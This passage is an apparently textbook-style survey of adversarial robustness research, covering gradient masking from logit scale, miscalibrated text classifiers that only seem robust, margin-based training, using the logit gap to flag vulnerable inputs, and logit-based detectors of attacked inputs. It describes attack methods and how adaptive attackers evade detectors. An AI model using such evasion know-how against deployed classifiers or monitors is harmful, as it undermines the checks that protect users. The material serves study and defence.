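| Adversarial training | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined method | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

Label smoothing lost almost four-fifths of its apparent robustness when the attack ran for longer. Its accuracy was even lower on other datasets, at 1.3% after 20 steps on the SVHN collection of house numbers and 0.2% on CIFAR-100.

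Logit pairing held up better on CIFAR-10, but its lead over adversarial training shrank from about three points to 0.7 under SPSA. The combined method's lead fell from almost six points to 2.5. Summers and Dinneen concluded that both methods probably mask gradients to some extent. They ran SPSA on only 1,000 images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points, so logit pairing's remaining lead could be due to chance.

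Summers and Dinneen report that Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-evaluated logit pairing on ImageNet in 2018 and found that it did not withstand PGD with many steps. The success on CIFAR-10 therefore came from networks that already had adversarial training and from an easier dataset.

Smoothing still gave some protection against attackers who can't see the network's gradients. When Summers and Dinneen made perturbations on a separate smoothed network, the target network, also smoothed, classified 67.3% of the pictures correctly after 10 attack steps and 60.8% after 1,000. An attacker who can see the gradients does far better, so these are not worst-case figures.

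### How logit scale hides the gradient

The size of the logits can itself mask gradients. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the picture is

∇L = Σⱼ pⱼ(∇zⱼ − ∇z_y), with the sum over the wrong classes j

The probability of each wrong class determines how strongly the attack pushes the picture towards that class. If the network is extremely confident in the correct class, all these probabilities are close to zero.

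Neural networks usually run in 32-bit single precision, where the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. With two classes and a logit gap of 20, the correct class's probability is 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which rounds to 1, so the computed loss is exactly zero. The table shows the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit, which is p − 1 for the correct class and p for the wrong one.

| Logit gap | Exact probability of the wrong class | Computed gradient, correct logit | Computed gradient, wrong logit |
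|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 20, single precision can still represent the wrong class's tiny probability because it is much finer near zero than near 1. The attack therefore still has the part of the gradient that raises the wrong class's logit, but the part that would lower the correct one is zero. The fast gradient sign method and PGD use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so small values don't stop them. Once the gap exceeds about 104, both parts are zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

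Gaps of 20 occur in ordinary networks, such as Ullah and Khojasteh's standard CIFAR-10 network, where a tenth of the gaps exceed 21. Dividing that network's logits by a temperature of 0.1 would raise the median gap from 14.4 to 144 and erase the gradient for more than half the pictures, without making the network any harder to fool. An attacker could undo the scaling in a copy of the network, find perturbations on the copy, and use them against the network itself.

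When logits are very small, the wrong classes have almost equal probabilities, so the cross-entropy attack pushes the picture towards all of them at once instead of concentrating on the easiest. This may explain why Shafahi and colleagues' heavily smoothed network, trained with a target of 0.095 for each of the nine wrong classes, did so much worse against the logit attack, which targets the most likely wrong class.

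### Text classifiers that only looked robust

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of logit scale in text classifiers. Their main example is DeBERTa, a language model they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacks change words or characters and use the resulting shifts in the model's probabilities as a guide. If the probabilities barely move, the attacks can't identify which changes are useful.

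Raina and colleagues first changed only the temperature of a standard network. One version's average confidence on clean reviews rose from 97.1% to 99.98%, and another's fell to 50.00007%. They also tested DDi, an adversarial training method that unintentionally made the network overconfident. They traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises the gradients during training, and found that adding this step to standard training also caused overconfidence.

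To remove the illusion of robustness, they rescaled the logits, ran the attack on the rescaled network, and tested the original network on the altered reviews. The table shows accuracy under two attacks, TextFooler, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters.

| Network | TextFooler | After rescaling | DeepWordBug | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.8% | – | 20.1% | – |
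| Standard, made overconfident | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Standard, made underconfident | 21.0% | 17.8% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| DDi adversarial training | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| Standard with gradient normalisation | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |

The overconfident version makes the same prediction as the standard network on every review, so its extra 37 points under TextFooler cannot be real robustness. DDi's apparent advantage also almost disappeared.

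For the overconfident networks, choosing the temperature that best matched confidence to accuracy on clean reviews was enough to remove the illusion of robustness. Low confidence produced a much smaller illusion, but the same method did not remove it, and the underconfident network still had 31.5% accuracy under DeepWordBug. For that network, Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature at which an attack succeeded most often.

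Rounding may contribute to the underconfident case. In single precision, numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so an average confidence of 50.00007% is only about 12 steps above 50%. Many small changes in the logits would be lost to rounding, so an attack could not use them.

Raina and colleagues found that training with a high temperature, rather than applying one afterwards, produced robustness gains that remained after calibration. With a training temperature of 200, the network with gradient normalisation reached 26.8% under TextFooler and 35.2% under DeepWordBug, up from 18.8% and 21.1%. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and training offsets this by pushing the logits further apart, so in this case wider logit gaps accompanied more robustness.

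### Smaller margins within adversarial training

Among adversarially trained networks, too, those with the smallest margins can be less robust. Some methods give more weight to training images near a class boundary, on the theory that these matter most. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) compares several of these methods with plain adversarial training.

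One such method, GAIRAT, sets each picture's weight by the number of PGD steps, κ, needed to fool the network:

w = ½[1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/S))]

Here S is the total number of steps and λ is a setting. If λ is 0 and S is 10, a picture that is already misclassified gets a weight of almost 1, while one that takes all ten steps to become misclassified gets about 0.00005. The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so giving more weight to the difficult pictures leaves almost none for the easy ones. Another method, MAIL, bases its weights on how far the correct class's probability exceeds the next highest.

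Kanai and colleagues measured the true-class margins on perturbed training images. With plain adversarial training, the margins formed two groups, one near zero and one larger. With the reweighting methods, they formed a single group near zero. These methods had shrunk the margins of the easy images without widening those of the hard ones.

Most of these methods beat plain adversarial training against PGD, but on CIFAR-10 several did much worse than plain training under AutoAttack. With an 18-layer network, plain adversarial training had 48.0% robust accuracy, GAIRAT 37.7% and MAIL 39.6%. MART and EWAT were partial exceptions. MART, which changes more than the example weights, did slightly worse than plain training on CIFAR-10 but better on SVHN. EWAT, which gives more weight to uncertain predictions, roughly matched plain training on CIFAR-10.

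Margins could be small just because the logits were scaled down, so Kanai and colleagues also compared each margin with the size of the logits' gradients. They counted the images whose margins were too small, given those gradients, to rule out a successful attack within the budget. Networks with more such images in the test set tended to have lower robust accuracy.

They then designed a loss to widen the margins of difficult pictures. The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and they applied it to the 40% of pictures with the smallest margins. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 49.4%. Applying the loss to every picture widened the training margins further but gave lower robust accuracy, because the network overfitted.

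### A logit-variance penalty in 2026

The search for a cheaper substitute has continued. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, combine a penalty on the variance of the logits with masking of the training pictures. With z̄ for the average of a picture's K logits, the variance is

V = (1/K) Σⱼ (zⱼ − z̄)²

For logits of 4, 2 and 1, V is about 1.56. Adding a constant to every logit changes the squeezing penalty but not V, though halving the logits still cuts V to a quarter.

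The masking procedure trains a standard network further. Whenever the network misclassifies a picture or has confidence below 0.2, the procedure finds the pixels with the largest product of pixel value and loss gradient, and partly replaces them with random values. A third term makes the network's output on the masked picture resemble its output on a picture of a single shade. Such a picture contains almost no information about the class, so this term may also reduce confidence.

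Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They compared it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. They used PGD and two attacks from AutoAttack that adjust their own step sizes. One of these two raises the cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss based on differences between logits. The table shows their ResNet-18 results.

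| Training method | Clean pictures | PGD, 20 steps | Adaptive-step, cross-entropy | Adaptive-step, logit differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 74.6% | 44.1% | 43.9% | 42.3% |
| Masking only | 85.3% | 77.6% | 77.0% | 1.3% |
| Masking and logit penalty | 87.6% | 62.7% | 36.9% | 43.3% |

Masking alone appears to be far more robust than TRADES under the first two attacks, but the third attack succeeds on almost every picture. The logit penalty and the uniform-shade term together raise accuracy under the third attack to 43.3%, but lower it under the other two.

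Under the most successful attack on each, the full method's robust accuracy is at most 36.9%, compared with 42.3% for TRADES. The full method's accuracy could be much lower, because the three attacks may succeed on different pictures. It also falls by 26 points when the attacker switches between two ways of raising the same cross-entropy loss, while TRADES loses 0.2, which is another sign of gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues point out that they mask no pictures at test time, but a network can learn during training to have uninformative gradients.

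The method did worse on the other two architectures. Its lowest results were 14.6% for a small vision transformer and 21.9% for EfficientNet-B0, compared with 32.5% and 28.1% for TRADES.

The ResNet-18 needed about 30% as much training time as TRADES, though the saving is smaller if that figure excludes training the standard network it starts from. Zhang and colleagues present the experiments as tests of a theory about gradients rather than as a finished defence, and say that they did not run the full AutoAttack. Kanai and colleagues ran it on a TRADES network of similar size at the same budget, and the network kept 48.8% robust accuracy, with 82.5% accuracy on clean pictures. The faster method is therefore at least 12 points less robust than a well-trained alternative from four years earlier.

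## Finding vulnerable inputs from the logit gap

Within a single adversarially trained network, inputs with larger logit gaps are usually harder to attack, so a small gap can help identify vulnerable inputs. A network's average gap, however, is a poor indicator of its robustness. Finding the gap for each input takes almost no extra computation because the network already produces the logits. Attacking every input to measure its vulnerability directly would be far too slow for most networks in use.

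### Comparing inputs instead of networks

The input margin is roughly the logit gap divided by the gradient gap, so inputs with larger logit gaps can be safer even though adversarial training makes logit gaps smaller. If the gradient gap is the same for every image in a network, images with larger logit gaps have larger input margins. In the invented example, an input with a logit gap of 14 was unsafe in the standard network, while one with a logit gap of 3 was safe in the adversarially trained network because the gradient gap there was much smaller.

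The ranking can fail if the gradient gap varies between images. An image with a logit gap of 3 and a gradient gap of 120 has an estimated input margin of 0.025, half that of an image with a logit gap of 2 and a gradient gap of 40. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) similarly relates a prediction's safe radius to the true-class margin divided by a bound on how fast the logit differences change nearby.

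Ranking inputs is most useful when their input margins differ widely. Li and Spratling (2025) found that many of the less vulnerable images used in adversarial training were still classified correctly after a perturbation about 30 times the budget. They moved each image along one adversarial direction, so a smaller change in another direction might have caused a misclassification.

### Margin consistency and its theorem

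Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its inputs have the same order by logit gap as by input margin. With d for the input margin and g for the logit gap, this means that for any two inputs

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when g(x₁) ≤ g(x₂)

They prove that if a network is margin-consistent, then for every budget there is a gap threshold that perfectly separates the vulnerable inputs in any finite set from the rest. They also state the converse, that a network with such a threshold for every budget and every set must be margin-consistent.

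For the first part, the threshold for any given budget can be the logit gap of the vulnerable input with the largest input margin. Every other vulnerable input has an input margin no larger than that, so its gap is no larger either. Every input that isn't vulnerable has a larger input margin, and therefore a larger gap.

For the converse, suppose the network is not margin-consistent. Input A might have an input margin of 0.05 and a gap of 2, while input B has an input margin of 0.025 and a gap of 3. With a budget of 0.025, only B is vulnerable, but any threshold high enough to flag B also flags A.

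The converse has an exception when two inputs have exactly the same input margin but different gaps. They violate the definition, but a threshold can still work because both become vulnerable at the same budget. Exact ties should be rare enough not to matter in practice.

Finding the vulnerable inputs at a single budget requires less than full margin consistency, because the order of inputs within the vulnerable group doesn't matter. Real networks are also only approximately consistent, and the theorem doesn't predict how many errors a threshold will produce for them.

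### Measuring the agreement

To test real networks, Ngnawé and colleagues needed an input margin for each image, so they used FAB (fast adaptive boundary), an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. They did not limit the size of FAB's perturbations, so that it could find a boundary for each of the 10,000 test images.

The estimated margin is only an upper bound on the true input margin. As a check, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had estimated margins above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

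They then measured how well the two orders agreed with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Four images make six pairs. If the logit gap and the input margin rank five pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. τ is 1 when the two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

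### Results on 32 networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Most came from RobustBench, and the researchers trained several ResNet-18s themselves. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. The false alarm rate is the share of invulnerable images flagged as vulnerable when the logit gap threshold is set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

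| Network | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False alarms | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| ResNet-18 with the highest correlation | 0.82 | 97.9% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| Most robust network, a WideResNet-28-10 | 0.73 | 96.9% | 17.9% | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, DyART training | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| WideResNet-28-4, MMA training | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% | 41.4% |

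For the plain ResNet-18, a correlation of 0.75 means about 87.5% of all pairs are in the right order. The AUROC is higher because it counts only pairs of one vulnerable and one invulnerable image, and many of the ordering mistakes are between two images on the same side of the budget.

Apart from the last two networks in the table, the CIFAR-10 correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 and the false-alarm rates from 13% to 33%. All 13 CIFAR-100 networks did well, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.85 and false-alarm rates from 12% to 30%.

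The logit gap also helped find vulnerable inputs among larger images. Across five ImageNet networks with a budget of 4/255, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.78, though this test used only 1,000 images. The lowest figure came from a vision transformer, which was also the most robust of the five. For ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.80.

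Margin consistency does not increase with robustness. The network with a correlation of 0.43 is the third most robust of the 19 on CIFAR-10, while the plain ResNet-18 is the least robust but has a correlation of 0.75. High robust accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the logit gap can be used to find a network's vulnerable inputs.

### Why two networks fail

The two failing networks were trained with DyART and max-margin adversarial training (MMA), both of which are designed to enlarge input margins directly. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes DyART as giving priority to the smallest margins. Another MMA network had the lowest correlation, 0.66, among the ten trained against Euclidean perturbations. Three networks are too few to show that the training methods cause the problem.

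Uneven weights in the last layer could also distort the order. With wᵢ for the vector of weights for class i, the distance from an input's features to the boundary between classes i and j is

(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

The logit gap is proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary only if the weight vectors are equally far apart. When Ngnawé and colleagues used the exact feature distance instead of the gap, the two low correlations rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45. Unevenly spaced weight vectors are therefore not the main cause of the low correlations.

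They suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances, at least in directions that cross a boundary. Moving an image twice as far towards the boundary would then move its features about twice as far. As evidence, they found that input margins correlated with the distance between an image's features and those of its closest adversarial example, and that this distance correlated with the logit gap.

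### Learning a replacement score

For the two failing networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network with five layers of 512 neurons to predict the input margin from the internal features. They used the attack to estimate the input margins of 5,000 training images, kept 1,000 of them for validation, and trained the small network on the rest to minimise the squared error.

| Network | Score | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False alarms |
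|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Logit gap | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| MMA | Learned score | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| DyART | Logit gap | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| DyART | Learned score | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.0% |

The features therefore contain information about vulnerability that the logit gap doesn't contain. With the learned score, the DyART network is about as usable as the weakest of the other CIFAR-10 networks, but the score still wrongly flags half of the MMA network's invulnerable images. It also requires the internal features, which a service that returns only logits or probabilities doesn't provide.

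### Working through 1,000 images

Suppose 600 of 1,000 images are vulnerable, which is realistic for the plain ResNet-18. It classifies 81.9% of clean images correctly but only 36.9% under attack, so about 45% are classified correctly but vulnerable. The 18% it misclassifies may also be vulnerable, so the total is between about 450 and 630.

1. Attack a separate sample of images to estimate their input margins, and label each image vulnerable if its margin is within the budget.
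2. Find the gap below which 95% of the vulnerable images in that sample lie.
3. Run the network once on each of the 1,000 new images and compute its logit gap.
4. Flag every image whose gap is at or below the threshold.

| Network and score | Vulnerable images flagged | Other images flagged | Vulnerable share of flagged images | Vulnerable images among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18, logit gap | 570 of 600 | 93 of 400 | 86% | 30 of 337 |
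| DyART, logit gap | 570 of 600 | 334 of 400 | 63% | 30 of 96 |
| DyART, learned score | 570 of 600 | 132 of 400 | 81% | 30 of 298 |

For the plain ResNet-18, the operator could leave 337 of the 1,000 images unchecked, of which about 9% would be vulnerable, and send the other 663 to a person or a slower check. For the DyART network, the gap flags 904 images, and the share of vulnerable images among them is hardly higher than in the whole set.

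The DyART network's actual mix of vulnerable and robust images is even less favourable. Its clean accuracy of 93.7% and robust accuracy of 63.9% imply that only 30% to 36% of its images are vulnerable. If 330 of 1,000 images were vulnerable, the gap would flag about 314 of them and 559 of the other 670, so 36% of the flagged images would be vulnerable.

### Thresholds do not transfer

The logit-gap thresholds that caught 95% of vulnerable images ranged from 1.20 to 11.04 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.36 to 3.42 on CIFAR-100. A threshold chosen for one network could flag almost all images or almost none on another. Setting the threshold therefore requires attack data for each network and each perturbation budget.

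The highest threshold, 11.04, belongs to the plain ResNet-18. About 77% of its invulnerable images have gaps above this value, so at least 30% of all its gaps must exceed 11. Seguin and colleagues found few gaps above five in a network with the same architecture and basic training method. They took their network from early in training, which may explain part of the difference. Adversarially trained networks can evidently have much larger gaps than theirs did, so the gap is a less reliable sign of how a network was trained.

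Ngnawé and colleagues also used the threshold to estimate robust accuracy without attacking the whole test set. They attacked a random sample of images, found the gap threshold that best reproduced the sample's robust accuracy, and counted the correctly classified test images with gaps above it. With 300 attacked images, the average error on CIFAR-10 was below two percentage points for most networks, but the estimates were poor for the two networks that failed. Reporting the sample's robust accuracy directly would give an average error of about 2.3 points for a network with robust accuracy near 50%, so the improvement may be modest.

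### Where the method stops working

All these results depend on the attack. If a network masks its gradients, FAB may overestimate the input margins, which would cause some vulnerable images in the calibration sample to be labeled as safe. Even with a good attack, a large gap does not guarantee that an image is safe. A bound on how fast the logits can change would guarantee a minimum input margin for each gap, but an image with a larger gap could still have a smaller input margin.

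The method is of little use for standard networks, because almost all images are vulnerable at a budget of 8/255. A much smaller budget would leave both vulnerable and invulnerable images to separate, but Ngnawé and colleagues tested only networks trained for robustness.

Long training could also weaken margin consistency. Networks trained well beyond the point where they classify every training image correctly tend towards neural collapse, in which images of the same class have nearly the same internal features. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that this could erase the differences that encode distance to the boundary, but they did not test this.

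They also did not test inputs crafted to produce a misleading gap. The adversarial examples that FAB found had very small gaps. On the plain ResNet-18, 99% of these gaps were at or below 0.06, far under the threshold of 11.04, so the method would flag those examples. But FAB stops close to the decision boundary, and an attacker who goes further can produce a large gap.

A flag is not evidence that the prediction is wrong, because vulnerable images can lie on either side of the boundary. The input margin also measures only the smallest change that would alter the prediction, so two images with the same margin can differ greatly in how many of the changes around them would do so.

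### Using the gap during training

Developers can use similar scores to choose which training images to attack. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Ye and colleagues that makes this choice by ranking the images on their true-class margins.

Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, applied the idea to microscope slides of lung cancer. Their networks divide each slide into patches, combine the patches' features with greater weight on the informative ones, and compute one set of logits for the slide. A small gap marks the slide as brittle and raises its weight in training:

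weight = 1 + γ × sigmoid((t − gap) / κ)

Here t is a gap threshold, κ sets how sharply the weight changes around it, and γ sets the largest increase in weight. With γ at 1.5, the highest value searched, a slide with a gap far below the threshold counts up to 2.5 times as much as one far above it.

Sabouri Rad and colleagues report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. They describe these as agreement between features and logits, so the figures are not comparable with correlations between logit gaps and attack distances. The figures also don't establish that the slides with the smallest gaps are the easiest to attack.

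The full method raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 92.0% to 95.2% on a collection of 143 slides. It also added two other terms to the loss, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the gap weighting. The transformer's accuracy was 73.1% on slides from another collection.

### Do perturbation tests add anything to the gap?

Another way to find fragile predictions is to alter each image slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, random noise, blur and JPEG compression. They combined the share of unchanged predictions and the average change in confidence into one score per image. Their networks had no adversarial training, and the main task was to find misclassified images,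 not vulnerable ones.

On clean images, the extra tests did worse than the original logits. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, the average AUROC was 81.9% for the perturbation score, 87.4% for the logit gap and 87.6% for confidence. The perturbation score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

Kalita and Singh explain this by considering what a changed prediction requires. The top logit and a rival must close the gap between them, and the most efficient way is for each to move half the distance. With a gap of 3, each moves 1.5, so the overall change in the logits has a Euclidean length of at least √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1. In general, a perturbation can change the prediction only if

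gap ≤ √2 × length of the change in the logits

The perturbation tests can therefore add information only if the logits of correctly and incorrectly classified images move by different amounts. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar logit gaps, the size of the movement distinguished right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 51.5%, close to chance.

The perturbation tests were more useful when noise or an attack had caused the network's errors. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the perturbation score's AUROC was 5 to 11 points higher than the logit gap's, and the score also helped with some attacked images. Adding the perturbation results to confidence raised the AUROC on noisy images by about 13 points when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination to labelled images with the same kind of noise, but by only 0.9 points when they fitted it to clean images.

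The same inequality gives a way to set a gap threshold without labels or attacks. The following example uses 1,000 calibration images and an allowed failure rate of 5%.

1. Apply the six changes to each calibration image, and record √2 times the largest resulting change in its logits.
2. Sort the 1,000 values and take the 951st smallest as the threshold.
3. Certify a new image if its logit gap is above the threshold.

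If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the chance that it is certified and one of the six changes alters its prediction is at most 5%. Across 84 runs, this happened to an average of 0.02% of images, and to 0.3% in the worst run. The rule certified 23% of images on average, but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The guarantee covers only these six mild changes, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 might still change the prediction on a certified image.

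## Detecting attacked inputs from logits

An attacker can change a classifier's prediction only by changing its logits, and the new logits may be unusual. A detector computes a score from the logits and rejects any input whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Detecting attacked inputs is harder than finding vulnerable ones, because an attacker who knows how the score is computed can look for a perturbation that keeps it normal.

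### Simple scores and an early test

The simplest scores are the top logit, the logit gap and the entropy of the probabilities, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. For the cat picture with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.52, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. An attack that leaves two classes almost tied produces a small gap and raises the entropy.

Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, measured the top logit of a standard MNIST network on clean digits and on digits that it misclassified after one of three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the input in a single step, while the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps, much like PGD. DeepFool moves the input toward the nearest class boundary until the prediction changes.

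If the top logits in each group were normally distributed, a detector that treated a low top logit as a sign of attack would have

AUROC = Φ((μ_clean − μ_attacked) / √(σ_clean² + σ_attacked²))

Here μ and σ are a group's mean and standard deviation, and Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. For BIM, the fraction is (16.5 − 10.8)/√(5.0² + 5.2²), or 0.79, and Φ(0.79) is also about 0.79. The last two columns of the table give the AUROC that Aigrain and Detyniecki measured using low confidence as the sign of an attack. The CIFAR-10 network was a standard WideResNet-28-8.

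| Pictures | Top logit, MNIST | AUROC of top logit if normal, MNIST | Measured AUROC of confidence, MNIST | Measured AUROC of confidence, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.5 ± 5.0 | – | – | – |
| BIM | 10.8 ± 5.2 | 79% | 76.0% | 14.4% |
| FGSM | 8.8 ± 2.6 | 91% | 85.6% | 89.5% |
| DeepFool | 3.4 ± 2.3 | 99% | 98.1% | 95.0% |

The same score can therefore be mediocre or nearly perfect at detecting attacked inputs, depending on the attack. Against BIM on CIFAR-10, confidence did far worse than guessing because the attacked picture had higher confidence than the clean one in about 86% of pairs, so a filter that rejects low-confidence pictures would reject the clean ones first.

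Aigrain and Detyniecki also trained a small three-layer network to recognise errors from the full list of logits. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for BIM from 14.4% to 97.9%, but its AUROC for DeepFool, 89.0%, was lower than that of confidence alone. Its training data included examples of all three attacks, so these results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The researchers also didn't test attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the small network.

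### Where the attack stops

Most of the difference between BIM and DeepFool comes from how far each goes past the decision boundary. In the invented standard network, DeepFool would stop when the two classes had almost equal logits. An attack that used the whole budget of 8/255 to maximise the loss would put the wrong class ahead by 48.7, compared with the correct class's original lead of 14.

An attacker can also stop at any gap in between. If clean pictures usually have gaps of about 14, the attacker can aim for 14, and then neither a lower nor an upper limit on the gap will detect the attacked picture.

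An attack can't push the wrong class as far ahead in the adversarially trained network of the same example, where the full budget changes the difference between the two logits by only 1.9. The wrong class starts behind, so it can't finish more than 1.9 ahead. A small gap should therefore be a more reliable sign of an attack in such a network, although the detector would also reject clean pictures with gaps below 1.9.

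### The noise test

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a score based on how the logits change when random noise is added to the input. An attack depends on many small pixel changes working together, and noise can disrupt them while leaving most of the original object's features in place. The original class's logit then tends to recover relative to the wrong class's logit. For a picture x that the network assigns to class k, the test works as follows.

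1. For every other class j, compute the difference z_j − z_k.
2. Add random noise n to the picture several times, and compute the average change in that difference, Δ_j = average of [z_j(x + n) − z_k(x + n)] − [z_j(x) − z_k(x)].
3. Compare Δ_j with its usual value on clean pictures that the network assigns to k. With μ_kj and σ_kj for the mean and standard deviation on those pictures, the score is s_j = (Δ_j − μ_kj)/σ_kj.
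4. Flag the picture if the score for any class exceeds that pair's threshold.
5. To guess the original class, take the class with the highest score.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the network gives dog a logit of 9 and cat 5. Under noise, the logits average 7 for dog and 7.5 for cat, so the cat logit minus the dog logit rises from −4 to 0.5, a change of 4.5. If noise usually raises this difference by 1 on clean dog pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the score is (4.5 − 1) / 0.8, or about 4.4. A threshold of 3 would flag the picture, with cat as the suggested class.

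Dividing by the standard deviation makes the test independent of temperature if the tester computes the reference values on the same rescaled network. The test requires one extra run of the network for each noisy copy.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The noise test relies on the wrong class's lead being fragile. An attacker who knows this can average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input to find a perturbation that keeps the wrong class ahead under noise, or can try to match the logits of an ordinary picture of the wrong class. Such adaptive attacks have defeated many detectors that did well against attackers who didn't know about the detector.

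Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) proposed an early detector in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that attacked inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, and showed that a statistical test could recognise batches of about 50 of them. Because the test cannot judge a single input, they also gave the classifier an extra output class for attacked inputs. This classifier caught more than 80% of attacked inputs on two of three datasets. They acknowledged in a footnote that newer work had defeated the approach with optimisation-based attacks, which need more computation.

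Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen defences, including the noise test, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. A high AUROC against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will stop someone who is trying to evade it.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

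Rejecting an attacked picture seems easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a classifier and detector together meet two conditions on a clean picture x:

- they accept x and classify it correctly;
- they either reject or correctly classify every input within distance ε of x.

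One can then build a classifier that has no option to reject and is correct on every input within ε/2 of x. Given an input x′, it searches everything within ε/2 of x′ for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's class. If x′ is within ε/2 of x, the search succeeds because x itself is in range. Any input it finds is within ε of x, so the detector's second condition ensures that the class is correct.

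A system that met both conditions at 8/255 for 90% of pictures would therefore imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at 4/255 yields a detector at 8/255. Both constructions require an exhaustive search that nobody can carry out for real images. The theorem applies only to worst-case detection and counts rejecting a clean picture as a failure.

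The reduction can be used to check whether a detection claim is plausible, by comparing it with the best robust classifiers at half the perturbation budget. Tramèr applied this check to thirteen published detectors and found that eleven of the claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. The reduction doesn't prove that detection is impossible.

### Is confidence a better warning after adversarial training?

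The small gradient gap of adversarially trained networks suggests that low confidence should be a better sign of attack in them than in standard networks. Grabinski and colleagues tested this on their matched pairs of networks, using confidence to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. On clean pictures, the two kinds of network did about equally well on average. Under PGD, only the adversarially trained networks' confidence still separated correct predictions from wrong ones. The same was true for separating clean, correctly classified pictures from successfully attacked ones.

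Most of the benefit disappeared under Square, an attack that makes random changes and doesn't use gradients. Standard networks detected pictures attacked this way almost as well as adversarially trained ones did. The paper is inconsistent about how well confidence predicts errors under this attack. According to the results section, it predicts them better in adversarially trained networks, but according to the discussion, it predicts them equally well in both kinds.

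Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained networks overfit the gradient-based attacks used in training. Another possible explanation is that the attacks stop at different points. They describe Square as changing a picture until the label flips, so it should leave a small gap even in a standard network, as DeepFool does. PGD continues past the decision boundary, and a standard network's large gradients then produce high confidence. Testing a gradient-free attack that also maximises the loss would help to separate the two explanations.

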